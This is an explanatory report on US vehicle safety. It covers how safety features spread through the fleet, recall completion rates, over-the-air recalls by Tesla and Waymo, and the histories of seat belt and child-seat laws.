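Suppose owners replace 5.5 percent of all cars each year and every new car has a new safety device. How fast the device spreads depends on which cars people scrap. If the oldest always go first, the share of cars with the device rises by 5.5 points a year, and the last car without it disappears after 1/0.055, or about 18 years. If people scrap cars at random, some of the scrapped cars already have the device, so each year's sales replace fewer unprotected ones. The share after *t* years is then:

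share = 1 − (1 − 0.055)ᵗ

This reaches 95 percent when 0.945ᵗ = 0.05, so *t* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.945), or about 53 years.

The order in which cars are scrapped has little effect at first on how many have the device, but it matters more later. After five years, 28 percent of cars have it if the oldest are scrapped first and 25 percent if scrapping is random. After 18 years, 99 percent and 64 percent do. Real scrapping falls between these two patterns. In this model, the average car would be about 9 years old if the oldest were always scrapped first and 17 if scrapping were random. The typical American passenger car is about 12 years old, according to Smart Cities Dive.

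The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) uses registration records to forecast how real features will spread.

| Feature | First sold (model year) | Share of vehicles with it, 2023 | Forecast year for 95% | Years from first sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | 80% | 2034 | 39 |
| Front crash warning or braking | 2000 | 32% | 2044 | 44 |
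| Lane departure warning | 2005 | 28% | 2045 | 40 |
| Automatic emergency braking | 2006 | 28% | 2045 | 39 |
| Automatic braking that detects pedestrians | 2011 | 21% | 2046 | 35 |

(The stability control figures include cars that merely offered it as an option, because the institute had no data on how many buyers chose it.)

Much of that time passes before most new cars have the feature. Stability control became compulsory on new light vehicles in September 2011 and is forecast to reach 95 percent 23 years later. Automatic braking was standard on 78 percent of new models in 2023 and should need another 22 years. Both periods are much closer to 18 years than to 53. Airbags were probably a bit faster, taking about 17 years for cars.

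Buyers also slow the spread of a safety feature when it is optional. Automatic braking had been an option on 15.7 percent of the vehicles on the road in 2023, but only about half of those vehicles had it.

These forecasts can slip. In 2015 the institute expected stability control to reach 95 percent in 2032, but it now expects that in 2034. It had assumed that new registrations would grow by 2 percent a year and now assumes 0.7 percent. Americans are also keeping their cars longer.

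The 2015 edition of the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* also estimated how much sooner safety features would spread under a mandate. Without one, front crash prevention would reach 95 percent of vehicles in 2045. Requiring it on all 2016 models would achieve this six years sooner, the largest gain for any feature.

A federal mandate would bring the 95 percent date forward by only six years because that date depends mostly on how long the last old cars stay in use. It would have a larger effect in the early years. At a replacement rate of 5.5 percent, model years 2016 to 2023 would make up between 36 and 44 percent of the fleet, depending on which cars people scrap. A 2016 mandate would therefore have put automatic braking in at least a third of vehicles by 2023, and probably about 40 percent, rather than 28 percent. IIHS and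 NHTSA instead negotiated a voluntary commitment from manufacturers to make it standard on most vehicles by 2022.

### Recalls

A recall is a manufacturer's formal duty to remedy a safety defect in products it has already sold. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) sets out the steps. Once the manufacturer or the agency decides that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a federal standard, the manufacturer files a report describing the problem and the free repair it will offer. It must write to owners by first-class mail within 60 days. If the repair isn't ready by then, the manufacturer sends an interim letter and a second one later. It then reports the number of repaired vehicles every quarter for two years and once a year for three more.

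The law puts nearly all the duties in a recall on the manufacturer. Rental companies must get recalled cars repaired, but other owners can ignore the recall notice.

NHTSA found that 62 percent of the light vehicles recalled by major manufacturers from 2018 to 2022 had been repaired by the fifth quarter of reporting. The Government Accountability Office's *Vehicle Safety* (2024) cites a repair rate of 69 percent for passenger vehicles recalled in 2018. The latest annual figures, from NHTSA (2026), show average rates of 67.0 percent for 2023 recalls and 73.4 percent for 2024 recalls, across all types of vehicle.

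The 73.4 percent figure is probably slightly too high. NHTSA counts a recall only after five quarterly reports, unless it reaches 100 percent sooner, so the March 2026 figures could include recalls from late 2024 only if they had reached 100 percent. The average has also fluctuated between 61 and 73 percent since 2014, so one good year doesn't establish a trend.

The age of the car matters most in whether a recalled vehicle is repaired. In recalls issued in 2022, owners had 83 percent of vehicles repaired when the oldest cars covered were 2022 models, but only 42 percent when the oldest were 2015 models. New cars go back to the dealer for servicing and warranty work, and the dealer knows who bought them, whereas older cars change hands and their owners use other garages.

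A late remedy also reduces the number of repairs. About 80 percent of vehicles are repaired when owners hear within 60 days that a remedy is available, compared with about half when owners wait more than a year. NHTSA suspects that people get frustrated or stop caring after being turned away once. From 2021 to 2025, 79 percent of vehicle recalls had a final remedy within two months, but those recalls covered only 53 percent of recalled vehicles because larger recalls often took longer. About a fifth of recalled vehicles, some 31 million, waited more than six months.

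The recall of Takata airbags covered cars up to 20 years old and ran into a severe shortage of replacement parts. By the fifth quarter of reporting, Mercedes-Benz had repaired 12 percent of its cars with Takata airbags, compared with 70 percent in its other recalls. NHTSA took over the scheduling and sent parts first to the cars at greatest risk, which were older cars and those exposed to heat and humidity. Completion rates have improved a lot since 2018, after more outreach and incentives for owners.

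NHTSA knows little about why a particular owner doesn't bring a car in for a recall repair. It has no data on owners' income or where they live, and it doesn't grade recalls by severity, so a wrong tyre-pressure label counts the same as a fire risk. Its statistical model uses the age of the oldest recalled car, the manufacturer and the wait for a remedy to predict completion rates, but it comes within 10 percentage points of the true rate for only 61 percent of recalls. GAO, which listed owners' awareness among the main factors in completion rates, recommended that the agency regularly study why owners don't get repairs. NHTSA agreed, but the recommendation was still open in January 2026.

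### Software instead of a workshop visit

An over-the-air update is a software change that a manufacturer sends to a vehicle wirelessly. The owner doesn't need to visit a dealer and, in many cases, only has to leave the car switched on and connected.

Software can change when a car brakes, what it warns about and which roads it will drive itself on. Sometimes it can also protect a weak part. Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars in early 2025 because drivers could lose power steering, according to Quartz (2026). The cause involved voltage irregularities and stress on circuit board components, and Tesla addressed both with a remote update. NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026. An update cannot replace a physical part such as a Takata airbag or a cracked fuel line.

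NHTSA's annual figures show how much of the recall problem software reaches. They include recalls that needed a part as well as an update.

| Year | Vehicles in recalls | Of which with an over-the-air remedy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.9 million | 2.0 million | 7% |
| 2022 | 31.0 million | 5.2 million | 17% |
| 2023 | 34.8 million | 2.7 million | 8% |
| 2024 | 29.4 million | 6.8 million | 23% |
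| 2025 | 29.3 million | 4.4 million | 15% |

The totals vary widely from year to year because a few large recalls dominate them. Tesla accounted for three-quarters of the vehicles in over-the-air recalls in 2024 but only 15 percent in 2025. Ford, which had 391 such vehicles in 2024, accounted for more than half in 2025.

Over-the-air recalls have much higher completion rates. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* gives the rates for individual recalls after two years of reporting. Tesla's five largest recalls reached between 96.5 and 99.7 percent, and its seven smaller ones between 69 and 89 percent. The list doesn't show which were software fixes, but the clear gap between the two groups suggests that most of the large ones were.

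### The Autopilot recall

The December 2023 recall of Tesla's Autopilot is a good test of how much this speed helps. Autopilot keeps a set speed and following distance and steers within the lane, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and be ready to take over.

NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot on 13 August 2021, according to Teslarati. It had received 11 reports of Teslas on Autopilot hitting parked emergency vehicles (Krisher, 2024, *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes*). According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 crashes received by the end of August 2023. They set aside 489 because there was too little data, the other driver was at fault, or Autopilot was off or unrelated to the crash.

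That left 467 crashes. In 211 of them, the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. In 111, it left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering, and in 145 it left a slippery road. Fourteen people died in these crashes. The agency concluded that Autopilot was easy to switch on and encouraged drivers to trust it, while its controls did too little to keep them attentive.

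Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023, 28 months after the investigation opened. It covered 2,031,220 cars, some of them 2012 models, and Tesla began sending the software that same month. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 90 percent of the cars had the update in the first quarterly report, for early 2024, and 98.8 percent had it by the end of 2025, leaving 23,728 without it. An ordinary recall with a 62 percent completion rate would have left about 770,000 cars without the fix.

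The update reached almost every car, but it is unclear whether it made them safer. On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed the original investigation and opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy works. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons, starting with 20 crashes in cars that already had the fix.

The 20 crashes in the roughly four and a half months after the update don't show whether it reduced crashes. They average fewer than five a month, compared with about 19 a month before the update if all 467 earlier crashes had happened in the two years after the investigation opened. But some of the 467 were older than that, and the 20 include only crashes that investigators knew about by April.

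The agency also told Tesla, in a letter Krisher describes, that investigators could find no difference between the warnings to pay attention before and after the update. Part of the remedy, a sharper slowdown to alert drivers when Autopilot has switched off, worked only if the driver turned it on, and drivers could easily turn it off. Tesla had sent out other updates, for hydroplaning and high-speed turn lanes, without making them part of the recall.

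Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, accused Tesla of trying "the least possible remedy". Missy Cummings of George Mason University doubted that any monitoring could solve the problem, because a driver facing the road can still be mentally "a million miles away".

In the protection formula, the update raised the share fitted to nearly 99 percent. The share used is unknown, and NHTSA asked Tesla how many drivers had switched on the optional part. The query was meant to determine the update's effectiveness, but by late 2026 the agency did not appear to have announced an answer.

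### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo owns its driverless taxis, so it can update the whole fleet without persuading individual owners, and it can see what each car did. This makes its fleet a good test of whether instant delivery of fixes solves the problem of delay.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, gives an almost day-by-day account of the recall. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. As a result, the software could wrongly classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car could drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out.

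Waymo finished most of the rollout in mid-September. Its monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. All 3,067 affected cars had the fix by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. Nobody was hurt, though police issued 12 citations. Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December, two weeks after every car had the fix.

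Waymo's software updates may not have been enough to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses. Schools in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases, according to The Robot Report. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 came after Waymo had assured the district that its updates would solve the problem. Waymo refused the district's request to stop service around schools, saying it believed the fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

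On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the school bus incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said the remedy was complete. The fix may have been incomplete, or a second fault may cause similar behaviour. The query is meant in part to find the cause.

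Waymo responds that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). This is evidence in its favour, but weaker than eight months without a citation would suggest, because schools close for much of the summer and police don't see every violation.

### When there is no fix to send

Two other Waymo recalls in 2026 began without a final remedy. On 20 April an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-per-hour road, detected the water, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, Waymo changed its cars' maps and weather rules to keep them off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still developing the permanent fix, and NHTSA asked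 for the missing description of the remedy.

In June Waymo recalled 3,871 units because the software could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) records that the remedy was again under development. In the meantime Waymo restricted freeway driving.

Restricting where the cars go is a crude countermeasure, but it can work within hours and doesn't require knowing how to fix the software. Waymo can do this because it owns the fleet. A manufacturer that finds a dangerous fault in cars it has sold can advise people not to drive them, but it can't keep the cars off a flooded road.

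### What a faster update leaves in place

About 31 and a half months passed between the opening of the Autopilot investigation and the end of March 2024, by which time about nine in ten cars had the update. Delivery took fewer than four of those months, so if Tesla had updated every car overnight, the process would have been only about a tenth shorter. For automatic braking, by contrast, getting the hardware into cars will take most of the 39 years.

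Investigations vary in length. NHTSA opened an inquiry into sudden braking in 695,000 Teslas in 2022 and closed it in July 2026 after finding little danger, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). An inquiry into a feature that lets owners move a parked Tesla by phone took a little over a year and ended in April 2026. By then Tesla had changed the software, and the agency knew of about 100 crashes but no injuries, as Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported. The connection that carries updates can shorten this stage too, if the company uses it to collect data and reviews the results. Waymo found its school-bus fault within weeks this way.

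Fast delivery also spreads mistakes quickly, as faulty automatic updates to computers have shown. The August 2025 release put the school-bus fault into Waymo's whole driverless fleet in about four weeks. The company released it in stages, which should catch faults early, but the first known case came after the rollout was nearly complete. A physical device spreads slowly enough that investigators have a chance to notice harm before most people own one. They had that chance with passenger airbags, though the permanent remedy still came years later.

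NHTSA classifies every recall with an over-the-air remedy as high-risk, along with repeat recalls and those involving airbags or school buses. But it still checks most remedies only after something goes wrong. Its query into Waymo's school-bus fix began almost a year after the last car received it.

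## Seat belts: from fitted to worn

A seat belt protects people only on trips when they fasten it, whereas a software update changes a car without any action by the driver. Nearly all new American cars had front belts by the mid-1960s, but it took until about 1991 for half of drivers to wear them.

### Getting belts into cars

Volvo began fitting three-point belts, which hold the chest as well as the hips, in 1959. From January 1968, the American federal standard required lap and shoulder belts in the outer front seats and lap belts in all other seats.

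The shoulder belt was nearly dropped from that rule. In August 1967, according to Albaum, GM showed regulators crash films in which unbelted people in the back seat flew forward and hit the heads of people wearing shoulder belts. The big American manufacturers then said they would leave shoulder belts out of the 1968 models they built before the deadline. William Haddon, head of the new federal safety agency, asked for data, and Volvo produced a study of 28,000 Swedish crashes. It found that nobody wearing Volvo's belts had died in a crash below 60 miles per hour, while unbelted people had died at speeds as low as 12.

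That settled whether belts worked, but the same study found that only about a quarter of the drivers had been wearing them, and only 16 percent of the 20-year-olds. Lap belt use in America was no higher. A third of motorists said they wore the belts, but observers who looked into cars found that a fifth did.

### Advertising, a buzzer and the interlock

The cheapest approach was to ask people to wear their belts. IIHS tested this on a cable network with 13,000 subscribers in a medium-sized American city. Half of them saw belt advertisements in prime time, as often as in a major commercial campaign, and the other half saw none. Belt use did not differ significantly between the two groups.

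Regulators then tried reminding people to buckle up. From January 1972, a federal standard required a flashing light and a buzzer that sounded for a minute if people in front had not done so. IIHS observers looked at 5,600 cars of that model year, about half of which had the buzzer. Drivers wore belts in 18 percent of the cars with the buzzer and 16 percent of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

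The ignition interlock of the 1974 models was much harder to ignore, because the car would not start without fastened belts. In an IIHS survey, 53 percent of drivers in interlock cars wore a belt, compared with 27 percent in cars with only the buzzer. The share wearing both lap and shoulder belts was 44 percent in interlock cars and 8 percent in buzzer cars. In their own surveys, GM found 55 percent of drivers wearing belts and Ford found 63 percent.

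William Coleman estimated that each percentage point of belt use would save about 165 lives a year. At that rate, a 26-point rise in every car would have saved some 4,300 lives a year, about as many as NHTSA now credits to frontal airbags. The gain would have shrunk, though, because owners were disconnecting the device, often with help from their mechanics. By March 1974, NHTSA already expected belt use in these cars to fall.

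By 19 October 1973, NHTSA had received over 400 letters about the interlock, and it estimated that more than 98 percent were hostile. Newspapers printed stories of faulty interlocks that left people stranded. GM, Chrysler, American Motors and Fiat had asked NHTSA to drop the requirement because they expected reliability problems, and the agency had replied that quality control was the manufacturers' responsibility. In August 1974 the House voted 339 to 49 to forbid the requirement. President Ford signed the ban on 28 October, a little over a year after the first interlock cars went on sale.

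The same law ended the requirement for a continuous buzzer. Manufacturers later brought back persistent reminder chimes voluntarily. These spread through the fleet while states were toughening their belt laws, so the national figures can't show how much the chimes increased belt use.

The interlock raised belt use more than anything else Americans had tried, but it did not last. It also stopped cars from starting for people who had done nothing wrong, such as drivers with a faulty sensor. A less annoying design might have survived, even if it had persuaded fewer people to wear their belts.

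### Victoria, and the decade America waited

In December 1970 the Australian state of Victoria passed a law that required people to wear seat belts or risk a fine of 20 Australian dollars. Belt use reached 75 percent in metropolitan areas and 64 percent in rural areas. In the first nine months, car occupant deaths were 24 percent lower in the metropolitan area and 13 percent lower elsewhere than in the same months a year earlier. By January 1972 every Australian state had a similar law. In New South Wales, belt use rose to three or four times its earlier level, and occupant deaths in 1972 were about 25 percent below the ten-year trend.

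American officials knew about this almost at once. A report for the White House science office cited Victoria's 75 percent in February 1972, and at least twelve state legislatures considered belt laws that year. The chairman of GM and the president of Ford supported the idea. None of the state bills passed, but Puerto Rico adopted fines in May 1973. Congress then offered states with belt laws up to 25 percent more federal safety money, but it withdrew the offer in 1974, soon after the interlock ban.

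Belt use hardly changed over the next ten years. According to a National Academies history, vehicle requirements, media campaigns and the short-lived grants had all failed to raise it by 1978. Britain was also slow to legislate, but belt use there rose to about 95 percent as soon as its law took effect in 1983.

### New York, 1984

New York became the first American state with a general belt law. From 1 December 1984, everyone in the front seat and children under ten in any seat had to buckle up. The maximum fine was $50, and police could stop a car just because someone in it was unbelted. Rood, Kraichy and McCartt (1987), in *Evaluation of New York State's Mandatory Occupant Restraint Law*, measured belt use at 16 percent in October 1984 and 57 percent the following April. By September it had fallen to 46 percent.

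The police had kept up enforcement. Courts recorded more than 30,000 convictions in 1985, spread fairly evenly over the year. But a smaller proportion of drivers thought the police were enforcing the law strictly. Support for the law grew from nearly two-thirds of drivers to 71 percent, so a backlash doesn't explain the drop.

Rood and colleagues estimated that the law saved 220 lives in 1985, an 18 percent reduction. If belts are 45 percent effective, raising use from 16 to about 50 percent should reduce deaths by close to that much. But the regional results don't fit that calculation. New York City had the lowest belt use and a 40 percent fall in deaths, almost as much as if everyone in the city had gone from never wearing a belt to always wearing one. Something other than belts, or chance, must have contributed there. Deaths fell by 11 percent upstate and 9 percent on Long Island, closer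 to what later multistate studies found.

Other states followed quickly, and 16 had belt laws by November 1985. Elizabeth Dole's condition that enough state laws would cancel the federal rule gave manufacturers a reason to lobby for belt laws. But a state counted only if its law met certain standards, including a fine of at least $25, so supporters of airbags pressed for laws that failed at least one of them. New Jersey set its maximum fine at $20. The fight over airbags probably brought belt laws to America years sooner, and it also made some of them weaker.

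### Tickets that drivers expect

New Jersey's law had another weakness, which many states copied. Police could ticket someone for not wearing a belt only after stopping the car for another offence. This is called secondary enforcement, whereas New York's law had primary enforcement, which let police stop a car for an unworn belt alone.

A review of 13 studies, summarised by Public Health Law Research, found that primary seat belt laws cut fatal injuries by a median of 8 percent compared with secondary ones. Belt use rises by 10 to 12 percentage points when a state switches from a secondary to a primary law, according to an NHTSA study reported by Automotive Fleet. Raising the fine from $25 to $60 adds 3 to 4 points, and raising it to $100 adds 6 to 7. Many states delayed adopting primary laws for years, partly because opponents worried that police would use them as a pretext to stop Black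 drivers.

North Carolina already had a primary law, but by 1993 only about 65 percent of people obeyed it. The state borrowed a Canadian method, which combined a short burst of intensive policing with heavy publicity about it, and called it "Click It or Ticket". *Increasing seat belt use in North Carolina* (Williams, Reinfurt and Wells, 1996) reports 6,364 checkpoints and 58,883 belt citations in two campaigns, in late 1993 and July 1994. The number of citations was nearly twice New York's convictions in all of 1985, although North Carolina had less than half as many people.

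Belt use passed 80 percent within six months, according to The Communication Initiative's *Impact Data*. When the state kept up enforcement but stopped the publicity, use fell sharply, then recovered when the publicity resumed. Similarly, belt use in New York fell along with drivers' expectation of a ticket, while convictions held steady. Advertising alone had no effect in the cable experiment. It seems to work when it tells people something that affects them, such as when and where police will be enforcing the law.

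The Click It or Ticket campaign has run nationwide every May since 2003. *Evaluation of the May 2007 Click It or Ticket Mobilization* (Solomon, Preusser and colleagues, 2009), a study for NHTSA, credits it with raising belt use faster and further than any other programme. That may be true of programmes but not of laws, since New York gained 41 percentage points in six months just by passing one.

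### The American figures

The long American series joins together several surveys that do not measure quite the same thing.

| Year | Share wearing belts | Whom observers counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 14% | Drivers in 19 cities |
| 1985 | 21% | Same |
| 1987 | 42% | Same |
| 1991 | 51% | Same |
| 1994 | 58% | Drivers and front passengers, national sample |
| 2000 | 71% | Same |
| 2012 | 86.1% | Same |
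| 2023 | 91.9% | Same |
| 2025 | 91.3% | Same, with a sample redesigned in 2024 |

Changes in how belt use was measured matter most in the early 1990s. NHTSA dropped its 19-city survey after 1991 and for a while combined the states' own counts, which gave 54 percent for 1991 instead of the survey's 51. According to one account based on another set of figures, a national enforcement drive then raised use to 62 percent by the end of 1992. Use was 58 percent in the first national sample, in late 1994. The earlier figures were probably too high, since a real drop in belt use is less likely.

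Since 1994, observers at randomly chosen roadsides or riding in expressway traffic have recorded, in daylight only, who is wearing a shoulder belt. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) covers 143,212 people and has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. Given that margin, belt use has been more or less flat since 2016, when it was 90.1 percent.

### Two uptake curves

A device built into new cars spreads only as fast as people replace their cars. If it also needs an action on every trip, its use has a separate uptake curve. By 1983, some 18 years after nearly every new car had seat belts, almost all cars on the road had them, but few people wore them.

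Belt use can rise much faster than fitment. Car replacement raises fitment by at most about 5.5 percentage points a year. Belt use in the 19 cities rose from 14 percent in 1984 to 46 percent in 1988, or 8 points a year, and in Britain it rose by more than 50 points almost overnight. A belt law can do this because it applies to old cars as well as new ones on the day it takes effect. Fitment doesn't fall, because people don't remove the belts, but belt use can, and in New York it did within months.

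Design can also increase belt use, as automatic belts did. In 1987, belt use was 99 percent among drivers with motorised belts that could not be disconnected and 95 percent among those with motorised belts that could. It was 77 to 83 percent for automatic belts without a motor, compared with 42 percent among all drivers in the same cities. People who buy new cars wear belts more than average anyway, so the automatic belts do not account for the whole gap. Still, they probably raised use by well over the five percentage points that NHTSA had refused to promise in 1981.

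Automatic belts were worn more often but were somewhat less effective, so they saved fewer lives than their usage rates suggest. In 1992 NHTSA compared them with ordinary belts worn at the 1983 rate. Motorised belts that could not be disconnected cut deaths by 16 percent. The three other types cut them by 7 to 10 percent, and two of those three results were not statistically significant. Wearing ordinary belts at the higher 1991 rate cut deaths by about 10 percent. Many automatic belts crossed only the chest and left people to fasten the lap belt by hand, and a Canadian study had found that people in such belts were more likely to be thrown out of the car.

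### The last tenth

In 2024 fewer than 9 percent of people in American front seats were unbelted, but 48 percent of the people killed in cars and light trucks whose belt use was known were unbelted. NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024* reports 9,758 unbelted deaths.

Part of the reason is simply that belts work. If unbelted people had deadly crashes no more often than anyone else, and belts cut the risk of death by 45 percent, the unbelted 9 percent would make up about 15 percent of the dead. The rest of the gap has to come from other differences between the two groups. Their size is easy to estimate:

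relative crash risk = (unbelted deaths / belted deaths) × (1 − effectiveness) × (belted share / unbelted share)

IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) lists 7,535 unbelted and 7,870 belted drivers killed in 2024. Since 91.2 percent of people wore belts, unbelted drivers had potentially fatal crashes at about 5.5 times the rate of belted ones. The same calculation for the mid-1990s gives a ratio of only 1.4, based on 12,739 unbelted and 6,974 belted drivers killed in 1995 and 58 percent of people wearing belts.

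The 2024 ratio is somewhat too high because it compares deaths at all hours with belt use in daylight. Using NHTSA's higher estimate of belt effectiveness in light trucks would also bring it closer to 4. Counting only daytime deaths gives a ratio of 2.4 in 2012 and 3.8 in 2024, so the upward trend is real even though the exact figures are uncertain. As careful people began wearing belts, those who still didn't were increasingly people who also drove at night, too fast or drunk.

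People who don't wear seat belts are disproportionately men, young people and pickup occupants. In NHTSA's *Occupant Restraint Use in 2025* (2026), 89.3 percent of men in front seats wore belts, compared with 93.8 percent of women, and people aged 16 to 24 had the lowest rate of any age group. The rate in pickup trucks was 85.6 percent, well below that in other vehicles. NHTSA's *Occupant Protection in Passenger Vehicles* (2025) shows the same groups among the people killed in 2023, when 59 percent of the pickup drivers who died were unbelted. Among people who died at night, 56 percent were unbelted, compared with 42 percent by day. Observers in Maine found 94.5 percent of people wearing belts in 2023, yet two-thirds of the occupants who died there were unbelted. Maine's figure rests on only 94 deaths, but Alabama shows nearly the same pattern with 641.

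If everyone who died unbelted in 2024 had worn a belt, about 4,400 to 5,900 of them would have lived. The lower figure is based on the 45 percent effectiveness of belts in cars, and the higher on the 60 percent effectiveness in light trucks. Either figure is at least as many as frontal airbags save. Each percentage point of belt use gained among these people should also save several times as many lives as a point gained among average occupants. In practice the gain per point will be smaller, because the next person to start wearing a belt is probably the most careful of those who still don't.

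Laws have produced most of the increase in seat belt use since 1984, but they can raise it little further. Thirty-five states now have primary laws, and belt use there is 91.9 percent, compared with 88.7 percent in the rest. Bringing the other states up to the same level would raise the national figure by about 0.6 percentage points. There is more room for improvement in rear seats, where only 84 percent of people aged eight and over wear belts. That figure drops to 58 percent when the driver is unbelted.

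## Child car seats: laws, use and incorrect installation

An adult seat belt doesn't fit a toddler, because the lap strap rides up over the soft abdomen. A small child needs a separate seat, which an adult has to buy, anchor in the car and tighten around the child on every trip. American states passed laws requiring child seats within a few years, while nearly all of them still refused to require seat belts for adults. Getting parents to use the seats correctly has taken far longer.

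### From booster chair to crash protection

The Bunny Bear Company began making child car seats in 1933. They raised children high enough to see out, which left the driver less distracted, but gave almost no protection in a crash. Ford introduced a safety seat in 1965 and withdrew it because of low sales. *More than Forty Years of Progress for Child Passenger Protection* (Stewart, 2009) dates the first seats designed for crash protection, Ford's Tot-Guard and GM's Love Seat, to 1968.

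The first federal standard for child seats took effect in 1971. It required a harness to hold the child and a seat belt to hold the seat, but no crash test. Instead, testers put a wooden block in the seat and applied a steady load. In 1972 Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, crash-tested 17 seats that had passed and found only five acceptable (Perry, Heathington and colleagues, 1980, *The Impact of a Child Passenger Restraint Law*, a University of Tennessee study for NHTSA).

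NHTSA proposed a crash test in March 1974, then spent years on the details, including the specifications for child-sized dummies. The test, a frontal crash at 30 miles per hour, became compulsory on 1 January 1981. For the ten years before that, a seat could meet the federal standard and still fail in a fairly ordinary crash. Several manufacturers were already building seats to pass an informal crash test, but parents had no easy way to tell those seats from the rest.

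### Tennessee's law

Tennessee passed the first child-seat law in 1977, a year after an earlier attempt failed. Much of the credit belongs to Robert Sanders, a paediatrician who ran a county health department. Wefing reports in the 1979 magazine article *Protecting Children in Cars* that seven major medical groups endorsed the bill and that many doctors appealed to legislators in person.

From 1 January 1978, parents driving their own cars had to put children under four in a seat that met the federal standard or pay a fine of $2 to $10. The federal standard did not yet include a crash test, so parents could obey the law with a seat that would not protect the child.

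The law also allowed an older passenger to hold the child instead of using a seat. Legislators accepted this exception, which advocates called the "babes in arms" amendment, after a colleague told them that the happiest day of his daughter's life was the day she carried her newborn home from hospital. But nobody can hold on to a baby in a serious crash. A car that hits something at 30 miles per hour and crumples by two feet slows at about 15 times gravity, so a 20-pound baby pulls on the adult's arms with a force of about 300 pounds.

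Police gave only warnings for the first six months. From July they could write tickets, and by 1 December they had written about 33, mostly to drivers they had stopped for something else.

### Use doubled, but deaths did not fall

Perry and colleagues stationed observers at shopping centres in five urban areas and three smaller towns in autumn 1977, then repeated the observations every six months for two years. Observers noted how each small child was travelling, and interviewers then asked drivers the child's age and inspected the seat. Nashville got television spots and billboards from the start, while other areas at first got only brochures and posters, so the researchers could compare the two. Car seat use rose more where publicity was heavier.

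*Evaluation of the Tennessee Child Restraint Law* (Williams, 1979) counted children in Tennessee and in a comparison state, Kentucky, which had no such law.

| Survey | Place | Before the law | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | Tennessee, statewide estimate | 9.2% | 18.7% (two years later) |
| Williams | Knoxville and Nashville | 8% | 16% (fourth month) |
| Williams | Lexington and Louisville, Kentucky | 11% | 15% (same month) |

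About half of the early increase in Tennessee might therefore have happened without a law. Williams also found that the share of children travelling in someone's arms rose from 23 to 28 percent in the two Tennessee cities, while it fell from 19 to 14 percent in Kentucky. Perry and colleagues, who covered more places over a longer period, found no significant change.

In Tennessee, deaths of passengers under four rose from 29 in the two years before the law to 41 in the two years after. The researchers could not explain the jump, most of which came in the second half of 1979. There were far too few deaths to show whether the law helped or harmed. Putting another tenth of children in seats that roughly halve the risk should cut deaths by about 5 percent, which is less than one death a year in Tennessee. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, detecting a 5 percent reduction would require data on about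 2,400 deaths, or about 160 years of such deaths in Tennessee.

Perry and colleagues compared children who were in car seats with children who were not. None of the 20 children whose deaths they investigated had been in a seat. Applying the death and injury rates of unrestrained children to those in seats, they estimated that seats had prevented 7 deaths and 40 injuries. The estimate of 7 deaths is probably too high, because it implies that about a quarter of the children in reported crashes were in seats, while the statewide estimate of use never reached a fifth. Parents had a reason to tell the police that their child had been in a seat even when that was untrue.

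### Why the states moved quickly

Every state had a child-seat law by 1985, seven years after Tennessee's took effect, whereas the airbag rule took 29 years. Part of this difference comes from the starting date chosen for each.

| Starting event | Child seats, to 1985 | Airbags, to 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| First crash-protective model on sale | 17 years (1968) | 24 years (1974) |
| First federal standard or notice | 14 years (1971) | 29 years (1969) |
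| First American law requiring them | 8 years (1977) | 7 years (1991) |

Progress on child seats was faster before the first law and about equal after it. It was also much faster than progress on adult belt laws, which legislators in 44 states had proposed without success by the mid-1970s.

The usual objection to belt laws, that people may take risks with their own lives, doesn't apply to a two-year-old. Paediatricians were respected advocates for car seats and presented them much as they presented vaccines. North Carolina researchers calculated that a child between one and five was 40 to 50 times more likely to die in a car crash than from the diseases doctors vaccinated against. The comparison is a little unfair, since those diseases killed so few because of vaccines. Car makers had little to lose, because parents paid for the seats and nobody had to redesign a car, and the roughly 18 companies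 that made child seats stood to gain. Because fifty legislatures decided separately, no single court or president could stop the laws the way the airbag rule was stopped.

Doctors seem to have had more effect on legislators than on parents. *A Brief Educational Intervention to Improve Healthcare Providers' Awareness* reports that a federal task force found insufficient evidence that doctors' advice to patients adds anything to laws and community programmes.

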